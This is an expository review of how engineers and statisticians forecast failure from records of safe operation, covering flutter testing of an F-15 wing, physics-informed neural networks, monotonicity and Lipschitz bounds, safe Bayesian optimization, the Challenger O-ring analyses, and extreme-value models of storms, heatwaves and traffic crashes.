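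The damping showed no trend toward instability until about 350 knots, where the dynamic pressure was already 58% of its value at flutter. Forecasts from slower flights were scattered, and some were invalid because the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed. This was partly because the bending mode, which eventually became unstable, was barely visible in some records. Only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping value. Once the data included speeds above 350 knots, all four methods converged near 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin performed best. The flutterometer's forecast dropped slightly after the first test point and then did not change, even after the F-15 had exceeded the forecast speed. It was below the true flutter speed throughout.

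Those forecasts combined data from different Mach numbers, which, strictly speaking, violates the assumptions behind several of the methods. Lind therefore also made separate forecasts at each Mach number, using flights at three altitudes. A dash means the method gave no valid speed.

| Mach | Damping | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | Envelope | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
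| 0.55 | 664 | — | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | — | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | — | — | — | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | — | — | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | — | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

*Predicted flutter speeds in feet per second.*

The most obvious failure is the ARMA forecast at Mach 0.65, which was 2,867 ft/s against a reference of 749 ft/s. The quadratic needed three good data points, and the flights at low Mach numbers supplied at most two. Nobody would have acted on this forecast, though, because it implies that sound travels at about 4,400 ft/s, roughly four times its real speed.

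The errors at Mach 0.80 would have been more dangerous than they look. At a fixed Mach number, a pilot raises the dynamic pressure mainly by descending into denser air. The speed in feet per second changes only because sound travels faster in warmer air, so a small difference in speed represents a large difference in load. In a standard atmosphere, the reference of 871 ft/s corresponds to about 464 knots equivalent airspeed, and the damping forecast of 882 ft/s to about 495. A pilot who trusted that forecast would have lost the wing while expecting another 30 knots of safe flight. The flutterometer's forecast of 852 ft/s corresponds to about 413 knots, which is below the reference and therefore safe, but not especially accurate.

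At lower Mach numbers, the flutterometer's predictions came within about 1% of the reference speeds, but this is weak evidence. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so Lind had to base the other reference speeds on the model's characteristics and assumptions about the wing. Predictions from a model should agree fairly well with reference speeds that also come from a model.

The flutterometer's forecast was conservative partly by luck. Lind attributes the excess conservatism largely to the original model, which predicted flutter at a speed 15 knots too low. The allowances then lowered the forecast by another 40 knots. If the model had predicted flutter at 510 knots, the same subtraction would have given a forecast of 470, above the speed that destroyed the wing. Lind was planning a test with a more accurate model to see whether the forecasts would still be conservative.

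Still, a forecast of 405 knots after a flight or two is useful when the other forecasts are scattered or invalid. It was 12% too low, but according to Tech Briefs, engineers commonly leave a 15% margin when damping trends suggest that flutter may be near. Lind suggests relying on the flutterometer at low speeds and on the flight data closer to flutter. At about 400 knots, the team would then have to decide whether the damping trend was clear enough to justify flying faster than the forecast flutter speed.

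A more detailed physical method is not always better. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) compared five methods on two simulated aircraft structures. Estimating the full equations of motion from the data worked best on simple systems, but fitting the damping or using the envelope function was more reliable on larger ones.

### Physics inside neural networks

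Flutter engineers write down a model and fit a few numbers to it. A physics-informed neural network has far more freedom, but its training penalizes it for violating a known equation. As *VERaiPHY* (2026) explains, training minimizes

*L* = *L*(data) + *λ* · *L*(physics)

The first term measures the error on the data, and the second measures how badly the network's output violates the equation at a set of chosen points. The weight *λ* balances the two. The chosen points need no measurements, so in principle an engineer could place some of them in untested conditions. *VERaiPHY* accepts that such networks can in principle extrapolate, but recommends validating them whenever they do. A hybrid model combines physics and learning differently, for instance by training a network to predict the error left by a physical forecast.

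*Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) reports a favorable result for networks that predict the magnetic flux in a fusion plasma. Outside the training range, a network trained only on data had a mean error of 10.17%, about forty times its error inside the range. The error was 10.37% for a network trained only on the Grad-Shafranov equation and 4.76% for one trained on both. In *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026), a tree-based model wrongly flattened the relation between a ship's speed and its power at speeds missing from the training data. Anchoring the model to a calm-water formula restored the steady rise, although a sensible curve is weaker evidence than a small measured error.

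*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) reports less encouraging results for a hybrid model that added a learned correction to a physical one. Its forecasts got worse when temperatures went beyond the training range, and it beat a purely learned network only in certain cases. The physical model alone was about equally poor inside and outside that range. Because the correction was learned from the training data, using it outside their range is also extrapolation, which matters more the more errors the correction has to fix.

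An incomplete physical model can still help. In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026), the physical model alone gave the worst predictions because it omitted part of the system, but a hybrid built on the same physics performed better outside the training conditions than a purely learned model. The distance from the training data probably matters too. *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several successes just outside the training data and a network that predicted fatigue cracks in gas turbine nozzles beyond its training range. These results don't show that such a network would find a failure boundary far from the data.

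### How physical models fail

The model may omit a mechanism. *Data-Driven Flutter Suppression via HODMD, DMDc and Constrained MPC* (2026) calculates that a simulated wing flutters at 45.4 meters per second. A simpler version that ignores the delay between the wing's motion and the air's response predicts 30.1 meters per second, about 34% too low. That error is on the safe side, but other omissions can cause unsafe errors. When Bennett left damping out of the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin and used only the two frequencies, the predicted dynamic pressure at flutter was 30% too high in one case. The simplified formula assumes the two frequencies meet at flutter, but in that case they never came close. Frequency measurements from slower flights could have given some sign of this.

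The equations may also be right while a number in them is wrong. In NASA's first computer model of the F-15 test wing, minor changes in mass produced extremely large changes in the predicted flutter speed, so the team replaced it with a model based partly on ground measurements. Ground measurements also have errors. *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation* (Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods of extracting frequencies and damping from the same ground tests of a flexible wing. The resulting flutter speeds differed by up to 5% from the benchmark, which was also a prediction. Numbers can also become outdated. The wing in Heeg's data fluttered at 85 psf in March 1994 and at about 76 psf that November. The engineers suspected that its composite plate had slowly deformed, but an inspection of the main structure found no damage.

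Assuming a physical relation can make limited data much more informative, but it also makes the estimate depend on that relation being accurate. In the wing section that Méndez simulated, frequency and growth rate changed together along a nearly straight line, with frequency changing about 3.75 times as fast. Frequency is easy to measure, so this relation could help determine whether the vibration was growing. In one test, using it cut the number of oscillations needed to get the answer right more than 95% of the time from 15 to 5. But an error in the assumed slope biased the estimated growth rate, and a large enough error reversed its sign, which would make an unstable wing look stable. Méndez therefore recommends validating the relation independently and treating it as uncertain when the model may be wrong.

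A neural network trained to satisfy a correct equation may still violate it away from its training points. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) finds that the largest violations lay beyond the original training region, mostly near the edge of the domain. Retraining on a few points with large violations and changing the network's activation functions cut the extrapolation error by an average of 40% across three equations. An engineer can check for such violations without failure data, using only the equation and the network. A network that passes this check may still mispredict the aircraft's behavior if the equation is wrong.

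## The case for monotonicity and smoothness constraints

An engineer without reliable equations may still know which direction is dangerous, or how fast a safety margin can shrink. The first can be expressed as a monotone relationship, which only moves in one direction, as when more load never makes a structure safer. The second can be expressed as a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change as conditions change. Both assumptions are much weaker than a physical model of the system, and they support different claims about where failure begins.

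### What one safe test certifies

Suppose that raising the temperature or pressure never makes a vessel safer. If the vessel has run safely at 300°F and 12 psig, it is also safe at any lower temperature combined with any lower pressure. One safe run therefore shows that the vessel is safe across a rectangle of conditions, most of which nobody has tried. It doesn't show that the vessel is safe at 310°F and 5 psig, because the temperature is higher, even though the pressure is lower.

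The comparison has to include every condition that affects safety. The Louisville vessel could run away well below its usual temperature once the vent was shut. We can infer from a safe run with an open vent that lower temperatures are also safe, but only if the vent is at least as open as it was in that run.

Under monotonicity, an observed failure would imply that all harsher conditions also lead to failure. But safe labels alone cannot show that any state fails, because a vessel that cannot fail would produce the same labels. They also cannot refute monotonicity, since that would require a failure under milder conditions than some safe run.

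*Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities Under Monotonicity Constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) uses these rectangles to bound the probability of failure, *p*, building on a method that de Rocquigny proposed in 2009. Suppose two independent inputs are each rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, with 1 the harshest. A safe test at (0.8, 0.9) shows that 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of future conditions are safe, so *p* is at most 28%. A second safe test at (0.95, 0.5) raises the share known to be safe to 79.5% and lowers the limit to 20.5%. If a test at (0.9, 0.95) failed, the 0.5% of conditions that are at least as harsh on both inputs would also fail, so *p* would be at least 0.5%. Without a failed test, the lower limit stays at zero.

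The rule of three needs many independent runs under ordinary conditions. Here the engineer can choose a few harsh tests, and the limits are certain if the assumption is true. But the engineer needs to know how often each condition occurs, and the limits get looser as the number of inputs grows. A safe test at the 90th percentile of every input certifies 81% of conditions when there are two inputs but only 35% when there are ten.

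Bousquet, of the French utility EDF, applies the method to computer simulations, where a failure uses up only computing time. Ordinary random sampling typically needs at least 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of one in a thousand well. The algorithm instead repeatedly tests a point whose outcome the earlier tests leave open and enlarges the safe or failing region accordingly, so the two limits close in on *p*. On a real plant that must not fail, only the upper limit can move. It may come close to *p* if many of the safe tests lie close to the failure boundary, but the engineer could not tell from the tests that it had.

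Designers can also build monotonicity into a neural network. If every weight is zero or positive, and no unit's output falls as its input rises, then the network's output never falls as any input rises, even outside the training data. Reversing the sign of the output gives a predicted margin that never rises with temperature. This network cannot predict that the margin recovers at 350°F, as an unconstrained one might. It can still predict that the margin levels off, because a flat line is monotone. If the training data contain only "safe" labels, a network that predicts "safe" everywhere satisfies the constraint and fits the data perfectly.

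### How fast a margin can fall

A limit on how fast a margin can change lets us convert the margin into a distance. If the margin is 10 and falls by at most 2 per degree, it takes at least 5 degrees to reach zero, so the next 5 degrees are safe. The failure boundary could lie anywhere beyond that, or it might not exist. To put a maximum on the distance to the boundary, we also need a minimum rate of fall. If the margin falls by at least 0.5 per degree, it reaches zero within 20 degrees. Monotonicity alone gives a minimum rate of zero, and therefore no maximum distance.

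These limits have to hold outside the records. In the cliff reactor, spare cooling stays at 40 kilowatts up to 300°F and then falls smoothly, by as much as 10.8 kilowatts per degree. Knowing only that the curve is smooth would not let anyone certify a temperature above 300°F. A chemist who could justify a limit of 11 kilowatts per degree could certify the next 3.6 degrees, and the true boundary is about 6.2 degrees away. An engineer who used the steepest fall in the records as the limit would get zero and wrongly certify every temperature.

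Pfister and Bühlmann do take the limits from the data, and they state the assumption this requires: slopes outside the support are no more extreme than slopes inside it. For a point at distance *d* beyond an observed point *x*₀, this gives

*f*(*x*₀) + *s*(min) · *d* ≤ *f*(*x*₀ + *d*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀) + *s*(max) · *d*

where *s*(min) and *s*(max) are the lowest and highest slopes in the data. They compute these bounds from every observed point and keep the tightest. If the slopes range from −2 to −0.5 and the margin at the edge of the data is 10, the margin four degrees further on lies between 2 and 8. When every observed slope is negative, both bounds continue downward, so a monotone decline carries over. In the reactor whose cooling jacket lost 1.5 kilowatts of capacity with every batch, the two bounds coincide and reach zero at batch 60. A second-order version starts from the slope at the observed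 point and limits the curvature instead.

In one illustration, Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to data from a linear relationship and from a curved one. The typical errors were almost the same, 0.31 and 0.30, so the quality of the fit did not reveal that the second line would be wrong outside the data. Their bounds stayed narrow for the linear data and widened for the curved data. The method can detect that extrapolation is risky if the slope already varies within the support, but it cannot do so for the cliff reactor, where the slope is constant until the records end.

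The recommended single prediction is the midpoint of the upper and lower bounds, because it minimizes the worst-case squared error. For a safety margin, the lower bound is more useful because overestimating the margin is much more dangerous than underestimating it.

The choice between the two assumptions also depends on the amount of data. *Monotonicity and smoothness*, a short statistical essay, explains that knowing a relationship is monotone helps a lot when data are sparse, while knowing only that it is smooth helps very little. Smoothness helps more when data are dense, because the error then shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/5) under smoothness but only *n*^(−1/3) under monotonicity, where *n* is the number of observations. These rates apply only where there are data. There are none beyond the edge of the support, so the sparse case is the relevant one there.

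### Enlarging the safe region by cautious trials

An operator who can run new tests can use each safe result to justify the next step. SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this while searching for the best setting of a machine, such as a robot's controller. It tries never to test a setting whose performance is below a safety threshold *h*.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the procedure. It begins with at least one setting that the operator knows to be safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimated curve with a band of uncertainty around it, provides a lower limit *ℓ*(*x*) on the performance at each setting *x*. A new setting *x*′ joins the safe set if

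*ℓ*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

for some setting *x* already in the set, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant and *d* the distance between the two settings. The algorithm then considers the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the set, tests the one with the widest band, and updates the model.

Suppose *h* is zero, the margin at the starting point is 10, and *L* is 2. The margin actually falls by 1 per degree, and measurements are exact. The first trial can go 5 degrees out, where the margin is 5. Measuring the margin there certifies another 2.5 degrees, and the next trial certifies another 1.25. The trials approach the failure boundary, 10 degrees out, without crossing it. But if the margin actually fell by 4 per degree, the boundary would be only 2.5 degrees out, and the first trial could land well beyond it.

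*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues with introducing safe methods of this kind to control and robotics. But Fiedler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every implementation before theirs had lost its theoretical guarantee. The proper width of the uncertainty band depends on an upper limit on the function's norm, and the norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Implementers had instead set the width by multiplying the model's standard deviation by a fixed number, such as 2, 3 or 4.

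Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function. Their own variant, LoSBO, does not use the norm for safety.

| Method | Never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
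| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

With a norm limit a quarter of the true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe test. The algorithm's guarantee of at most 1% applies to each function separately, so the average of 0.86% does not show that the algorithm is safe for a plant resembling the worst function. With a limit twice the true value, no tests were unsafe, but 68% of runs never got started.

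*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge, or therefore ensure that algorithms relying on such a bound are safe in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate the norm from data instead. This takes some care, because earlier work found that the norm of a fitted function underestimates that of the true one, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Some newer methods, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), still assume that the norm is known.

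LoSBO replaces the model's lower limit with the latest measurement minus *E*, the largest possible measurement error. If both *E* and the Lipschitz constant are correct, every test is certain to be safe, however poor the statistical model is. LoSBO has a perfect record in the table, but Fiedler and colleagues computed the Lipschitz constant from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real plant. They point out that estimating the constant from experiments doesn't solve this when safety requirements are strict, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

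Choosing a very large constant avoids this risk but can stop the search early. In *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), an overestimated constant stalled the search before the certified region reached the boundary. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes antennas in simulated networks, describes the opposite error, where assuming a smoother function leads to more exploration but a higher risk of choosing unsafe settings.

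### The *Challenger* O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On January 28, 1986, *Challenger* launched at 31°F. Hot gas leaked through one of these joints, and all seven people aboard died. The 23 earlier flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step from that range to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation."

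These records cover only one side of the temperature range. Every earlier shuttle had survived its launch, but seven flights had heat damage to their O-rings. The records therefore count as data from safe operation only if failure means losing the shuttle rather than damaging a seal.

The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed a chart of those seven flights. The coldest flight had three damaged O-rings, but one at 75°F had two, and the points formed a rough U. The group concluded that the history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry's *Challenger* uses a pair of charts to show that the analysts had left out the 16 undamaged flights, which they thought carried no information about temperature. Including all 23 flights makes the danger of cold much clearer. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones.

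Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk from the data available that night. They treated each flight's six joints as independent, which gave 138 observations, and assumed that the log-odds of erosion change linearly with temperature *t*:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* · *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the primary O-ring in a given joint erodes. At 31°F their estimate had a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1, so on average about five of the six joints would erode. Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle. After further steps, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and 2% or more at 60°F.

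Lavine (1991) objected that the answer depends on the chosen curve. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, developed the point by fitting six models to the same data. Three S-shaped curves, which differ only in the formula that turns a straight line into a probability, gave mean estimates of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 at 31°F. Adding a squared temperature term to the logistic curve, which lets the curve reverse direction, lowered the estimate to 0.54. Yet these curves nearly coincide over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown. A model with no temperature effect gave 0.05, but the data were strong evidence against it. Draper weighted all six models by how well the data supported them and again got a mean of 0.88, with a wider 90% interval of 0.33 to 1.

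Lavine also made an estimate without fitting a curve, assuming only independence and that cold never makes erosion less likely (monotonicity). The properties of rubber support the second assumption. On the coldest flight, two of the six joints had primary O-ring erosion, a rate of 0.33. Monotonicity implies that the rate at 31°F is at least as high, so the estimate is anything from 0.33 to 1. Even the 0.33 is uncertain because it comes from six joints on one flight. At 95% confidence, the true rate on that flight could be as low as 0.06.

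Dalal and Hoadley responded in a comment under the title of Lavine's article, *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991). The dispute matters more for the estimate than for the launch decision. If each joint had a 0.33 probability of erosion and the joints were independent, the chance of erosion in at least one of the six would already be about 91%. Draper found that allowing for uncertainty about the curve strengthened the conclusion that the risk at 31°F was unacceptable.

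Monotonicity was informative here because the records included damage. If all 138 joints had been undamaged, the same assumption would have allowed any erosion rate from 0 to 1 at 31°F.

### When milder conditions are more dangerous

Some systems can fail when a variable is either too high or too low. In the AIChE accident, the reactor exploded after operators resumed the feed at 25°C, which was too cold. Cold slows a reaction, so unreacted feed can build up and later release its heat all at once. An engineer who assumed that lower temperatures are always safer would have wrongly concluded from the hundreds of earlier successful batches that 25°C was safe too. Assuming monotonicity would be more reasonable for the amount of unreacted feed in the vessel, since more of it never makes the vessel safer.

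Constraining a model to the wrong direction can hide a warning in the data. Suppose a process has margins of 2, 6, 10, 6 and 2 at 30, 34, 38, 42 and 46°C, and the margin keeps falling by 1 per degree outside that range. At 25°C it is then −3, which is inside the failure region. The best-fitting sequence that never rises with temperature is 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, because it averages away the rise from 2 to 10. Any monotone extension of it predicts a margin of at least 6 at 25°C. The raw readings contradict the assumption, but an engineer who looks only at the fitted curve will not see this. An engineer who knows that the process can fail at both low and high temperatures can instead assume that the margin falls in each direction away from 38°C. Under that assumption, the safe readings at 30°C and 46°C imply that every temperature between them is safe, but they don't imply that 25°C is.

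## The case for extreme-value statistics

Even if a plant's settings never change, ordinary variation can push a reading past the failure limit. Extreme value theory uses the high readings in a safe record to estimate how often this will happen. Monotonicity and Lipschitz constants don't provide such an estimate.

### From high readings to higher ones

The usual method, peaks over threshold, discards most of the record. The analyst picks a high threshold *u*, keeps the readings above it, and studies how far above it they go. As the threshold rises, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution. Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem, and note that it holds for a large majority of well-known distributions. If *p* is the share of readings above the threshold, then

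P(*X* > *u* + *y*) ≈ *p* · (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter *ξ* determines how quickly large excesses become rare. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *p* · e^(−*y*/*σ*), which has a light tail. If *ξ* is negative, no reading can exceed *u* − *σ*/*ξ*.

The generalized Pareto distribution appears because it keeps its form when the threshold moves. Among excesses larger than *v*, the share that also exceed *v* + *y* is

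(1 + *ξ*(*v* + *y*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*) / (1 + *ξv*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*) = (1 + *ξy*/(*σ* + *ξv*))^(−1/*ξ*)

This is the same formula with a new scale and the same shape. A limiting distribution must have this property because raising a threshold that is already very high should only rescale the excesses.

Suppose that 1% of readings exceed the threshold, the scale is 1, and the system fails 6 units above the threshold. With a shape of 0.2, the probability of failure is 0.01 × 2.2⁻⁵, or about 1 in 5,200 readings. With a shape of 0 it is about 1 in 40,000. With a shape of −0.2 the tail ends 5 units above the threshold, so failure is impossible.

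Analysts usually estimate the scale and shape by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. With *k* independent excesses, the standard error of the shape is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*. In the example, ten thousand readings would give 100 excesses. If the true shape were 0, the 95% interval would then run from about −0.2 to 0.2 and include all three answers. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about a million readings, and about 25 of those would already be failures.

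Small samples also tend to produce errors in the dangerous direction. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, show that maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape parameter and overestimate the scale parameter when there are few excesses. These errors partly offset each other, but forecasts far into the tail still tend to underestimate extreme events.

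Choosing a threshold means trading off bias against variance. A low threshold biases the fit by including ordinary readings that the theory does not cover, while a high one leaves so few readings that the estimates become erratic. Analysts often plot the estimated shape against the threshold and look for a stretch where it stays level. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, point out that these plots are hard to judge and that rules of thumb vary from the top 5% of readings to the top 12%. They instead estimate the threshold along with the other unknowns. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026).

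Even a good threshold leaves some bias because the theorem describes a limit that no real record reaches. For a bell curve, the limiting shape parameter is 0, but fitting the top 1% of readings gives about −0.1, so the fit implies a maximum that the bell curve does not have.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast requires a measured quantity that leads to failure. In Louisville, fitting a tail to the pressure in normal batches might have shown roughly how often such a batch would reach 75 psig, but it would not have shown how often the vent valve would stick.

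The same mechanism must also produce the readings inside and outside the observed range, which was not the case at T2. Conditions must be stable too, or the analyst must model how they change. In the reactor with mineral scale in its cooling jacket, spare capacity fell with every batch, so fifty readings of it do not come from one distribution.

Safe-only data can violate these assumptions because people intervene. If operators vent a vessel whenever its pressure reaches 60 psig, few readings go much higher, and the fitted tail may end near 60 psig. That apparent maximum would no longer hold if the operators failed to act.

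Safe data can partly test whether an extreme-value model fits, but only up to the largest reading. Belzile and Davison modeled floods in Venice using the highest sea levels of each year. The model fitted each year's two highest levels, but including the third gave signs of a poor fit, so they left it out.

### Several variables, and regression beyond the data

Some failures require two quantities to be high at once. There is no single formula for this case, but Engelke and colleagues describe a common approach. The analyst first puts each variable on a scale where the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*. If the largest values of the variables tend to occur together, then shrinking a failure region *A* toward the origin by a factor *t* makes it more probable by a factor of about 1/*t*:

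P(*X* in *A*) ≈ *t* · P(*X* in *tA*)

Suppose a vessel fails when temperature and pressure both exceed their 1-in-1,000 levels, the levels that each exceeds once in 1,000 readings. This has never happened, but both have exceeded their 1-in-100 levels at the same time once in every 300 readings. The formula estimates that failure is ten times rarer, or 1 in 3,000.

This forecast relies on the dependence between temperature and pressure persisting in the tail. If they were independent, going from the 1-in-100 levels to the 1-in-1,000 levels would make a joint exceedance a hundred times rarer instead of ten times rarer. Some pairs of variables are clearly related at moderate levels but become nearly independent at the highest ones. In the example, when one variable exceeds its 1-in-100 level, the other also exceeds its own a third of the time. The forecast depends on whether that fraction stays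 near a third or falls toward zero at higher levels, and the record shows the fraction only at the levels it covers.

The progression method, which Buriticá and Engelke proposed in 2024, predicts a response when an input is larger than any in the training data. It converts both quantities to a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with exponential tails, while preserving the order of the values. Extreme value theory then implies that, in many cases, the median response at a large input *x* is close to

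*ax* + *bx*^*β*

where *a* lies between −1 and 1 and *β* is at least 0 but less than 1. The analyst fits this curve to the largest inputs, extends it, and converts the result back to the original units, which requires a fitted tail for each quantity.

If strain grows as the square of load, for example, ranking the observations by load or by strain gives the same order. On the Laplace scale their relation is a straight line, and converting back to the original units restores the curve. Buriticá and Engelke show that the relative error stays under control outside the range of the data, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

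Extreme-value methods assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. They can estimate the risk from a load so rare that it has not occurred yet, but they do not justify a forecast for a plant whose owner has decided to run it hotter. Researchers have also used fitted tail distributions to set conformal alarm thresholds and to forecast rare failures of language models.

### A storm and a heatwave

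On December 15, 1999, 410.4 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. The storm killed an estimated 30,000 people. Analysts had fitted the annual maxima with a Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape parameter at zero. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) reports that no diagnostic had indicated a bad fit. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) reports that this model gave such a day a return period, or average waiting time, of 17.6 million years.

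The 1999 storm seems to have violated the assumption of a single mechanism. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes an analysis that sorted the airport's rainfall events since 1961 into three types. Most of the other large events came from local convection, but this storm belonged to a type with long rainy periods and a heavy tail. Most of the high readings from before it were therefore weak evidence about that type of storm.

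In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest killed hundreds of people. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to summer maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2020 at 438 US weather stations. They treated each station separately and allowed for greenhouse-gas warming. At more than 38% of stations, the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated upper limit, so the model had given it a probability of zero.

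The evidence for a new mechanism here is mixed. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports that earlier heatwaves had similar ingredients, but that several of these ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021. Zhang and colleagues describe one difference from known cases: condensation over the Pacific had warmed the air before it sank and heated further. Weather forecasters predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead. They used current observations and atmospheric physics, while the tail models used only past maxima and a few slowly changing conditions.

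### Covariates, pooling and honest intervals

Defenders of extreme value theory attribute such failures to careless use. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalyzed the Venezuelan record and concluded that the storm had been much more plausible than earlier analyses indicated. They recommend using all the available data, accounting fully for uncertainty, allowing for changing conditions, and interpreting the limit theorems with care. Sisson and colleagues extended the work and reported return periods for the 1999 rainfall under several models, all fitted without data from the storm.

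| Model | Return period (years) |
|---|---:|
| Annual maxima, shape fixed at 0 | 17,600,000 |
| Annual maxima, shape estimated | 4,280 |
| Same, averaged over uncertainty | 660 |
| Daily data, averaged over uncertainty | 260 |
| Same, with two seasons | 130 |

An event with a return period of 130 years has about a one in three chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. The largest improvement came from no longer assuming that the shape parameter is zero, which shortened the estimated return period about 4,000-fold. The other three changes together shortened it about 33-fold.

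Averaging over uncertainty about the tail's shape raises the estimated risk because heavy tails contribute most of it. In the example with a failure limit 6 units above the threshold, if shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 are equally likely, the average probability of failure is about 1 in 14,000, nearly three times the probability for a shape of 0.

The tail can change with covariates, which are recorded conditions such as season. *On Bayesian Curve Fitting Via Auxiliary Variables* (2009) found a heavier tail in the Venezuelan dry season, when the storm struck, than in the wet season. Newer methods use random forests or neural networks to let the threshold, scale and shape depend on many covariates at once, but they can't account for conditions that nobody recorded.

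Pooling combines data from related places. When Zhang and colleagues added drought, El Niño and urbanization as covariates, the share of stations where the observed temperature exceeded the estimated limit fell from 38% to 28%. Sharing climate information between nearby stations reduced it to 10.3%. Accounting for heatwaves that affect many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. The 95% intervals for the limits then included the observed temperature at every station.

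A model can achieve this just by having very high limits, and the pooled models' limits were very high at many coastal stations. The result shows that the heatwave was no longer impossible under the model, but not that the model gave it the right probability. Both reanalyses were also done after the disasters. The researchers left the extreme events out of the fits, but they designed the new models knowing what the earlier ones had missed.

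Belzile and Davison fitted 142 daily rainfall totals above 27 mm from before the Venezuelan storm. They estimated the median of the 50-year maximum at 148 mm, with a 95% interval of 120 to 261 mm from their improved method. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so a symmetric one could badly understate the risk. The interval is for the median, which the maximum should exceed in half of all 50-year periods, so the 410 mm storm doesn't contradict it. But a planner who treated 261 mm as a ceiling on future rainfall would have been disastrously wrong.

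Building for cautious estimates can also be expensive. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, the model that Sisson and colleagues prefer predicts a 100-year daily rainfall of 416 mm and a 1,000-year daily rainfall of 1,404 mm. The best-fitting Gumbel model predicts 232 mm and 312 mm. Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that hydrologists have objected to predictions as high as theirs on physical grounds, and that engineers may be unable to afford to build for them.

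### Crash rates from near misses

Traffic allows repeated tests because a road junction has many near misses and, over a few years, usually some crashes. The margin is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, which reaches zero in a crash. Researchers take the lowest value from each encounter, reverse its sign so that closer calls have higher values, and use the fitted tail to estimate how often time to collision would reach zero.

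An early test estimated right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic signals from eight hours of observation. Seven estimates fell within the ranges implied by the crash records. The estimates were very uncertain, and a simulation suggested that matching the precision of four years of crash counts would take three to six weeks of observation.

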